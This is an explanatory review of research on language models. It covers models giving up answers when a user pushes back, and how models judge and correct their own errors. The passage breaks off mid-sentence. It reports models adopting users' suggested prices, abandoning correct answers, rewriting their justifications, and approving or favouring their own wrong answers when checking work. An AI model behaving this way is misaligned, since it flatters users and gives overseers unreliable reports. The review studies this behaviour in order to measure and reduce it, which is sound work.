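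*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, July 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. Without a challenge from the user, Claude typically recommended $65 and GPT $58. The user then asked whether the model was sure and added that somebody, such as an intern or the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a different price.

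When the suggestion was about 20% above the model's usual price, Claude adopted it exactly in 97.5% of conversations after one challenge, and GPT did so in 32.1%. When it was about 55% above, Claude did so in 63.6% and GPT in 0.8%. GPT's response also depended more on who made the suggestion. GPT accepted the smaller increase 15% of the time from an intern and 67% of the time from McKinsey, whereas Claude accepted it at least 94% of the time regardless of the source.

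Giving a price first made Claude easier to sway. When the same $78 suggestion came before its first answer, Claude matched it only 14.8% of the time. When Claude changed its price after a challenge, it also wrote a new justification. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a mid-range shirt. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it adopted that price and described the shirt as a luxury product.

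Cohen and Hage-Youssef summarise this as the effect of a single "Are you sure?", but their challenge also gave a number and a source. A T-shirt has no single right price either, so most of these changes can't be counted as abandoning a correct answer. Accepting the $160 suggestion comes closest to a clear error, because that price was far outside the product's intended range. Claude accepted it 12.6% of the time after one challenge and 83.4% of the time after up to five, while GPT never accepted it.

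Some results suggest that Claude models yield and GPT models don't, but those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 point the other way. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of challenge. Huang and Zhang compared two kinds of challenge on their moral scenarios. A fairly confident statement of the opposite verdict raised GPT-5 mini's rate of change by 38 points, while a mild challenge that named no verdict raised it by 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 3 and 15 points, and Claude Opus 5 hardly moved under either challenge. Across ten models, the ranking under one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to the ranking under the other.

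Both kinds of challenge had much larger effects on scenarios where a model's repeated answers were already split. A test of mostly easy questions will therefore make models look firmer than they are on close calls.

### Training on approval as a cause

The usual explanation for this behaviour is that developers train models to win human approval. A chat model first learns to predict text, and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate example conversations. Next, in preference training, it learns to produce the replies that people, or models standing in for them, rate highest. If raters prefer replies that apologise to replies that defend the original answer, the model will learn to apologise.

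Sharma and colleagues tested whether human raters prefer replies that agree with the user, using 15,000 pairs of replies that raters had compared. GPT-4 labelled the replies for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful replies.

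They then tested the preference model that scored replies during Claude 2's training. When a user stated a misconception, the model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a detailed correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

This is good evidence that preference training can reward agreement. It is weaker evidence about abandoned answers, because in these comparisons the user was mistaken from the start and was not questioning something the model had said. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its preference training began. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that training, but two forms decreased when the researchers used the preference model only to pick the best of several replies.

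Two newer studies tested open models after each stage of training. In one, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 model versions multiple-choice questions and then replied to their answers, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their right answers. Every later version abandoned right answers more often than the text-prediction model it was trained from, even on questions where the two had been equally certain. Tülu 3 gave way most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after preference training, while OLMo 2 gave way more often after each stage.

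*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used longer rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, on mathematical and medical questions. The table shows how often models changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Text prediction only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
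| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The studies report conflicting results for the earliest stage, probably because they challenged the models differently. Unlike a bare objection, a rebuttal contains claims, and Yao and colleagues found that even models trained only on text prediction defer to claims in the prompt. Many of those models' free-form replies were also incoherent, which makes their rates in the table less reliable.

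The studies agree that preference training made the OLMo models more likely to abandon their answers and Tülu 3 less likely. Preference training can therefore strengthen the habit, but it isn't the main source in these models. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can run the same test on Claude or GPT, because it requires the model versions saved between training stages.

Laban and colleagues suggest a simpler cause that could arise during supervised training. Training conversations may contain few challenges, mostly after wrong answers, so a model learns to change its answer when challenged. They trained Mistral-7B on conversations in which challenges followed right and wrong answers equally often. In the best version, challenges reduced accuracy by 3.8 points, down from 9.5 before the training. Balanced examples evidently reduce the habit, but this doesn't prove that an imbalance in the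 original training data caused it.

### What a challenge tells the model

Someone who thinks models are stubborn can accept all of these figures. People seldom ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they believe, so the question suggests that something is wrong. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and users question 10% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Then only 44% of the questioned answers are right. A model that has learned this from real conversations has a reason to doubt any answer that a user questions. Its doubt is little evidence of how it checks its work when nobody has objected.

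Pawitan and Holmes tested a version of this argument by telling the models that asking for a double-check was routine, so that the request would not imply criticism. The share of causation questions on which the models changed their answers fell from 17% to 4% for GPT-4o, from 61% to 50% for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 87% to 71% for Mistral. Implied criticism seems to explain most of GPT-4o's changes but only a small part of the other two models'.

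Who makes the suggestion also matters. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models documents containing the evidence they needed, along with a candidate answer. When a user insisted on the candidate, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss lost 67 right answers and gained 5, out of 493 cases. When the assistant confidently made the same kind of suggestion, it lost 17 and gained 7. Of the 67 right answers lost when the user insisted, about half became refusals and only 19 became the user's candidate.

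If models were sensibly treating a challenge as evidence, they would give up weakly held answers much more readily than firmly held ones. Yao and colleagues found that they often did when the user objected without naming another answer. But when the user named one, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave up even their firmest answers nearly every time, which the researchers call compliance. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes a similar split in reasoning models under pressure, where the model's check can work and its reasoning trace still reach the right answer, but the final answer defers to the user.

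The two views can both be right about the same model, which might re-check its answer repeatedly without changing it, then abandon it when a user expresses doubt. To separate the effect of the user's advice from the effect of the model seeing its first answer, an experiment has to vary the advice and whether the model can see that answer independently.

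## The view that models excuse errors because they are their own

People often spot mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own, and some researchers think language models have a similar weakness. If they are right, a model leaves errors in its answers that it is able to correct, because the answers are its own. Testing this requires keeping the error the same and changing only whether it is attributed to the model or to someone else.

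### One error in two places

Tsui (2025) ran this test in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting errors in conversations. In one version, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues from a wrong answer placed in its own turn, as if it had just written it. The text is the same in both versions except for the markers showing whose turn it is.

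Tsui counted how often the model went on to reach the right answer and defined the *blind spot* as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn) / (share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 20 of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A model that corrects 8 in the user's message and 2 in its own turn also has a blind spot of 75%. The figure measures how much worse a model does in its own turn, not how many errors it leaves uncorrected.

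Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table shows the average share of errors they corrected in each of three tests. The last column shows results for a variation where Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

| Test | Planted errors | User's message | Own turn | Own turn with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 wrong answers to trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
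| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 errors that GPT-4.1 added to solutions of school problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 real errors from another model's solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models differed enormously. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B corrected 0.4%.

Most closed models don't let outsiders write part of the model's turn, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst on the trivial questions, where it corrected only 42.7% of the errors in its own turn. Lack of knowledge clearly wasn't the cause, because it corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message.

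These results are more striking because models tend to defer to users, which would make them less likely to correct the user's message and so shrink the blind spot.

However, the results don't show that ownership is the reason. The model has to reply to a wrong answer in the user's message, whereas a wrong answer in its own turn may look finished, so it can just stop, as it did in Tsui's example with 1 + 1. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate whose turn contains the error from where the error falls in the conversation, and therefore claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship. The user doesn't ask for a check in either version, so the blind spot is weak evidence of what happens when a user does.

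### What models learn from polished examples

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct most of the planted errors when given a one-word prompt. But "Wait" both keeps the model from stopping and suggests that something is wrong. Every planted answer was wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often the same word would make a model replace a right answer with a wrong one.

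Tsui's explanation is that models rarely see corrections during training. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning usually leave out the mistakes they made and fixed. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in several training datasets. In five ordinary datasets, the typical example contained none. In two datasets of reasoning traces, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning traces are much longer, and "But" and "However" have many other uses, so these counts exaggerate the difference in corrections.

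A training experiment provides better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%, from about 90% to 22%. On GSM8K-SC, the model corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. Over 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics. A small part of the fall in the blind spot came from the model becoming worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three tests, which also lowers the measure.

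Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning, corrected an average of 12% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 84% with reasoning on. With reasoning off and "Wait" added, it corrected 87%. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to the many current models that reason before they answer.

### What changes inside the model

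Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Tsui recorded these numbers at the last token of each planted error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's turn. Tsui calls the average difference between the two recordings the *conversational-role direction*.

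Tsui then subtracted this direction from the model's internal state while the model processed an error in its own turn. This made the state more like the one a user's error produces. On GSM8K-SC, the share of errors Llama corrected rose from 1.9% to 31.4% at the highest strength, and Qwen's rose from 19.0% to 60.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had almost no effect on this test. At the highest strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a model's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user.

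This is good evidence that the models' representation of conversational role affects whether they correct an error. But it can't be the whole explanation, because both models still corrected their own errors less often than errors in the user's message on this test. "Wait" also barely moved the models' internal state along this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

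*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a mathematical explanation. Petrova and Vejsiu treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model keeps writing. If h_t is the state at step t, the matrix J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} describes how a small change in one state affects the next. Multiplying these matrices over T steps gives F_T, which describes how a disturbance changes from the first step to the last. The *spectral radius* of F_T, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues.

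If every step multiplies a disturbance by 0.9, only 12% of it is left after 20 steps, whereas a factor of 1.05 makes it grow to 2.7 times its original size. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem is that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1, because the error then keeps influencing the text and makes the wrong continuation seem as plausible as the right one.

The mathematics supports much less than this. Disturbances do fade under repeated application of F_T when ρ is below 1, which is a standard result. But the proof simply assumes that a lasting disturbance hides an error and that a fading one lets the model find it. It also assumes that F_T doesn't govern how the model detects errors in the user's message. A model processes its own text and the user's text through the same layers, so the proof is assuming the difference that the theorem should explain. The proof also assumes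 that each step's state is the previous state plus an update. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, information passes this way from layer to layer within a token, not from one token to the next.

A second theorem gives the minimum strength that a word such as "Wait" needs in order to trigger a correction:

κ* = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, the minimum is 0.026, well below the 0.243 that Petrova and Vejsiu give as the strength of "Wait". But according to their first theorem, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot to fix. When ρ is 1 or more, the minimum is zero or negative, and they call it vacuous. The proof also has a more basic problem, because its algebra requires the word's strength to be below κ*, but its conclusion requires it to be above κ*.

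Petrova and Vejsiu's measurements fit their main theorem. Two ordinary models had values of ρ above 1.2 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had values below 0.82 and blind spots below 10%. But the two groups are so far apart that almost any other difference between reasoning and ordinary models would fit the results equally well. Petrova and Vejsiu also argue that models need reinforcement learning to acquire self-correction and can't get it from supervised fine-tuning. But their proof covers only fine-tuning on examples without errors, and Tsui achieved the 76.0% reduction with supervised fine-tuning on examples that contained corrections.

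### Errors the models made themselves

The main weakness of the 64.5% figure is that Tsui planted the errors. A model that would never output 1 + 1 = 3 can easily correct that answer when a user gives it. A model's natural errors are different because it produces them in its own attempts at a correct answer.

Tsui therefore ran a second test with mathematical and factual errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these errors into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind-spot formula is not useful here because Tsui chose errors that the models had failed to correct in their own turn. With the share corrected there at zero, the formula gives 100% for any model that corrects even one error in the user's message.

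The same model can correct planted errors far more often than its own. When the errors were in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 90% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC but only 6.4% of its own errors from ProcessBench, a set of model-written mathematics solutions. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% and 9.9%, respectively. Some of this difference arises because ProcessBench includes very hard problems. Without its two hardest sources, both models still corrected only about 12% of their own errors.

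Moving the error to the user's message would get these small models to correct about 4 to 11 of every 100 natural errors they had left uncorrected. The rest would remain, either because the model lacked the knowledge to correct them or because it failed to use that knowledge whether the error was in its own output or in the user's message. The 64.5% figure therefore can't mean that models excuse about two-thirds of their own mistakes.

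Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. That is reasonable, but the effect of conversational role could be smaller, because the models might have corrected some of these errors on any second attempt, and the test had no control for that. The samples were also small, with 76 to 274 errors each, so the true rates could be several percentage points higher or lower.

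This result also helps reconcile Tsui's findings with those of Kang and colleagues, since a model can be good at correcting errors that someone else inserted and still be poor at finding its own. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues tested re-checked their work constantly but corrected few of their wrong answers on the hardest problems.

### Telling a model that the work is its own

Another way to test whether authorship matters is to leave the work unchanged and tell the model who produced it. Psychologists have long studied a related effect in people, *choice-supportive bias*, which is the tendency to view an option more favourably after choosing it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models and 284 people for this bias. Participants chose between two options and then commented on neutral traits of each. GPT-4o scored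 the comments from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

People averaged 2.11 for the option they chose and −2.17 for the one they rejected. Most of the models showed the same bias, but in many it was weaker. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues changed the instruction's wording from "was chosen" to "was chosen by you". The average score of the chosen option rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and that of the rejected option fell from −1.6 to −2.3. Telling a model that it made the choice can therefore shift its judgement, at least when the options are about equally good and neither choice is a mistake.

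*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten then graded the selections. Because the models only picked from a list, they couldn't recognise their work by its writing style. Without labels, most models gave their own selections higher scores, but this advantage largely disappeared after Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders. They also had to exclude two models whose scores varied too little. On every criterion, at least 81% of these models' ratings fell on two adjacent scores.

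Ten models scored selections of similar quality that were labelled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The first label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the second, whether or not the label was true, and all ten models gave higher scores under it. In a second experiment, with research proposals, the same kind of label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

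This is the best evidence that authorship in itself can make a model more lenient. But the effect is modest, and neither task had a right answer, so nobody knows whether such a label would lead a model to accept an error it would otherwise catch. Chae and colleagues also stated authorship outright, whereas a model reviewing its last answer in a conversation usually has only implicit authorship as a cue. Researchers have also tested implicit authorship in ratings of code patches.

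Evidence from medicine counts against this view. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly weakened this preference, though it should have strengthened it if authorship were the cause. The models also favoured answers from other models in the same family by about as much as their own. This suggests that the models prefer answers that resemble their own, whoever wrote them.

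### Recognising and favouring its own writing

A model could also favour its own unlabelled work if it recognised the writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made this idea influential. Panickssery and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model which summary it had written and, separately, which it preferred. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition.

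They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4's average preference score for its own summary fell from 0.73 with the correct labels to 0.32 with the wrong ones. On the other dataset, the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels hardly affected Llama 2. Human raters judged the models' summaries to be closer in quality than the models' preferences suggested. But Panickssery and colleagues described all this as initial evidence, because a correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference and their preference scores didn't account for which summary in each pair was better.

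Even in that study, recognition depended on having two summaries to compare. GPT-4 almost always denied having written a summary when it saw only one, even if it had written it. A model checking one answer also has no second text to compare, though the conversation may show where the answer came from. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten newer models and found that they consistently failed to recognise their own text. They tended to attribute text to GPT or Claude models, which they seemed to associate with high quality.

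The evidence that models favour their own wrong answers has also weakened. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model often chooses its own wrong answer over a better one because it can't tell which is right. To account for this, they replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the model still chose the wrong one. The difference between the two rates is a version of own-error excess for choices between two answers.

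Across repeats of four earlier studies, the judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of their apparent self-preference. In the repeat of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. The remaining 10.4% was unevenly spread. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers 23 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-72B did so 19 points more often. Those two figures come from fewer than 60 questions each, but they are too large to dismiss.

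A model judging answers might favour its own wrong answer because the wording is familiar or because it agrees with the content. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate these two explanations using reading-comprehension questions. Replacing just two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. They then had the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own style. The preference grew stronger, though they had expected it to disappear. With no difference in style left, the judge seemed to choose whichever answer it agreed with.

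In a final test, the researchers swapped the explanations, attaching the judge's to the competitor's answer and the competitor's to the judge's. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the competitor's correct answer when it came with their own explanation, so familiar wording could outweigh their original choice. The two weaker models became more likely to stick with their original wrong answer, even though it now came with the competitor's explanation.

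## The view that models miss their errors because they would repeat them

On this view, a model approves its own wrong answers because it checks them with the same knowledge it used to write them. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and then approve it when asked to check. It would approve the same answer from a student or another model, so the approval does not come from a bias toward its own output.

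The view also explains why a model might accept its own errors more readily than other models' errors, which can look like favouritism. Suppose a model checks an answer by solving the question again and approving the answer if it matches the new one. Asked for the capital of Australia, Model A answers Sydney 70% of the time, Canberra 20% and Melbourne 10%. Model B answers Canberra 60% of the time, Melbourne 30% and Sydney 10%. Most of A's wrong answers are "Sydney", which A will usually give again, so A approves 62.5% of its own wrong answers. Most of B's wrong answers are "Melbourne", which A rarely gives, so A approves only 25% of B's wrong answers. Model A therefore has an own-error excess of 37.5 points, even though it has no information about which model wrote each answer.

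### Checking answers about medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this excess without telling models whose answers they were judging. They tested six small vision-language models on five sets of questions about medical images. After a model answered a question, it was shown the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context, labelled as a "proposed answer", and judged the answer correct or incorrect. A separate text model graded the answers against reference answers, and a human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 answers.

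On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with rates from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The published averages imply that they also accepted just over 80% of their right answers, so a verdict of "correct" was very weak evidence that an answer was right. Medical images may be an unusually hard case, since in a smaller comparison five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

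Jin and colleagues then had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, which produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. They did not state in the prompt which model had written an answer. Some models are more lenient checkers than others, and some make more convincing errors, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for both and isolated the effect of a model checking its own error. They expressed this effect as an odds ratio.

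The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of accepting one are 60/40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises those odds to 3.48, so the model accepts about 78% of its own wrong answers. An odds ratio of 8.53 would raise the share to about 93%. The same ratio makes a smaller difference when acceptance is already high. Starting from 90%, a ratio of 8.53 adds only about 9 percentage points.

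All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. The last two columns of the table show how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers in a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, after similar adjustments.

| Model | Odds ratio, own wrong answers | Excess on wrong answers (points) | Excess on right answers (points) |
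|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

The own-error excess averaged 17.6 points, even though nothing indicated who wrote the answers. Researchers who find a similar excess inside a conversation therefore can't attribute it to cues that the model wrote the answer unless they first subtract the excess that appears without such cues.

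The models also favoured their own right answers, by an average of 10.5 points. This fits the view well, because a model that solves the question again will tend to agree with its earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong, and will reject other models' right answers to questions it gets wrong. The preference was 7.1 points larger for wrong answers, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that general self-preference can't fully explain the effect on errors. But Gemma alone accounts for more than half of that gap, and three of the six models show almost no gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

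Jin and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause. Possible causes include shared blind spots and a recognisable style of answering. The prompt asked for concise answers, which leaves little room for style, but the experiment can't rule out style as a cause.

### Solving the question again without the first answer

If models miss errors because they would repeat them, they should make the same errors when they start over. Jin and colleagues tested this on a sample of about 1,500 wrong answers by having the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. In a stricter count that counted correct new answers separately, 75.7% of the errors recurred, 16.0% were replaced by a different error or an unclear answer, and 8.3% were replaced by the right answer.

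Models were especially likely to repeat errors they had approved. In a follow-up on one dataset, the models answered again with randomness turned off, and the results imply that they repeated about 90% of the wrong answers they had approved. Turning off randomness makes repeats more likely, so this figure shows that the errors were stable, but not that the models reasoned their way to them twice.

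However, checking an answer isn't quite the same as solving the question again. Jin and colleagues also tried using a second attempt as the check, approving an answer whenever the two attempts matched. Across the five datasets, this method approved about 90% of wrong answers, compared with 71% when the models judged the answers directly. So the models rejected at least 19% of the wrong answers when judging them but would have given the same answers again. Direct judging still wasn't much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it also rejected about three times as many right answers as the matching method did.

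Jin and colleagues also tested how much the verdicts depended on the image. They replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, usually from the same type of question, and asked for the verdict again. The models kept 74% of their mistaken approvals and 80% of their correct ones. The replacement may have shown the same medical finding, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the image. But if they had approved right answers because of details in the original image, they should have withdrawn many more of those approvals.

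### Five rounds of feedback

A mistaken approval does more harm when it guides the next attempt. Jin and colleagues built a loop in which a model answers and a fresh context of the same model judges the answer. The first model then receives the verdict and its explanation, and answers again. After five rounds, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were wrong and accepted, depending on the dataset. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were right.

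These figures don't show how often models kept their wrong answers, because a model could replace one wrong answer with another and have the new one approved. The feedback also included a request for "a corrected answer" even when the verdict was "correct", which may have led models to change right answers. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

The researchers' fix, MirageCheck, is based on the idea that checking an answer requires asking the model a different question from the original one. It applies only to answers the model has already approved, and every step uses the same model in a fresh context.

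1. *Contrast.* The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, which gives it a rival answer. It then turns the disagreement into a neutral question about the image, without seeing the image. If one answer placed a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might ask on which side the shadow lies.
2. *Measure.* The model sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
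3. *Bind.* The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The approval stands only if it picks the original.

MirageCheck lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from about 71% to between 40% and 45% (two of the published averages disagree). The best competing method, which has the model describe the image before it sees the proposed answer, lowered it to about 59%. But with MirageCheck, the share of right answers accepted also fell, from just over 80% to between 62% and 64%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from about 55% to about 60%. Guessing would give 50%.

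Only part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers. On one dataset, balanced accuracy rose by nearly eight points with MirageCheck but fell by one point when Jin and colleagues withdrew the same number of approvals at random. MirageCheck needs about nine requests to the model per answer, and a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts did not perform as well.

In the five-round loop, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started. It prevented the damage from false approvals but didn't help the models find many right answers. This is roughly the result to expect if most of the errors came from things the models didn't know or couldn't see. Because MirageCheck gave the models no outside information, it also shows that they could have caught some of the errors they approved.

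### Similar models make poor checkers

If shared knowledge is the problem, a checker should also miss the errors of models that resemble it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models as checkers on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. Each checker judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families.

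One study measured the benefit of a check as *verifier gain*, the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of those that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves, slightly larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, so self-checking is the extreme case of checking by a similar model.

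Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. One reason may be that strong models have already removed their easier mistakes while solving the problem. An error that survives a check during the solution is likely to survive another afterwards. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

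The most direct test is to give a judge the same wrong answer written by two models. Roytburg and colleagues did this as a side check on their study of self-preference. The judge chose between a right and a wrong answer on mathematics, general-knowledge and programming tasks. The wrong answer came either from the judge or from another model that had reached the same final answer, so only the working differed.

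Eight of the 11 judges favoured their own version no more than the other model's. The exceptions were Llama-3.3-70B (13 points), Qwen2.5-32B (12 points) and Qwen2.5-72B (8 points), all large models. Agreement with the answer seems to be enough to explain the preference for most judges. It is not enough for these three, which may have preferred their own wording or reasoning, because both versions reached the same wrong answer.

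### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A model that judges answers using its own knowledge will often prefer its own answer for a good reason. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tried to separate justified from harmful self-preference. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on MATH500, MMLU and a set of short programming tasks. They didn't tell the models which model had written each answer, and they had them judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

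Chen and colleagues used the pairs in which exactly one answer was right to define two measures:

- *Legitimate self-preference* is the share of a judge's choices of its own answer in which that answer was right.
- *Harmful self-preference* is the share of pairs with a wrong answer from the judge and a right one from the other model in which the judge still chose its own.

The rates of legitimate and harmful self-preference can both be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs, and the judge chooses it in 92 of those. In the other five pairs, the judge chooses its own wrong answer four times. Its self-preference is then 96% legitimate (92 of the 96 times it chose its own answer) and 80% harmful (four of the five pairs in which its own answer was wrong).

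Qwen2.5-72B's results on MATH500 were close to this, with 97% legitimate and 86% harmful self-preference. On MMLU the figures were 84% and 74%. Models that were better at a task were generally also better judges of it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. But on MATH500 and MMLU, better models also tended to have higher rates of harmful self-preference, meaning they were less likely to recognise the mistakes they did make.

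This pattern doesn't prove favouritism, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare how a judge treats its own errors with how it treats other models' errors. When Roytburg and colleagues added that comparison, the average self-preference on MATH500 fell by 99%. Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points there, but on only 20 questions.

Chen and colleagues also found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned before giving a verdict. On MATH500, it fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B. Models trained to write long reasoning traces usually showed even less. Reasoning can help a judge discover that its earlier answer was wrong, which again suggests that knowledge and effort limit how well models catch their own errors.

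Roytburg and colleagues got less consistent results when they repeated this part. When the models reasoned before giving a verdict, Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU fell from 23 points to 10, but Qwen2.5-7B's excess on MATH500 rose from 9 to 19. Reasoning first evidently doesn't reliably remove whatever favouritism remains.

### A model's own errors and planted ones

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues studied how a model decides whether to confirm an answer. They gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B and told it to answer without reasoning. They then showed the model its answer, labelled "Your answer", asked whether it was correct, and finally asked for the correct answer.

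Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It confirmed 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, or about 91% overall. When it answered again, its accuracy rose to 79.2%.

To describe such results, Kumaran and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell signals from noise. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well a checker separates right answers from wrong ones. The *response criterion*, written c, measures how far it leans towards "yes" or "no" in general. Their standard definitions are

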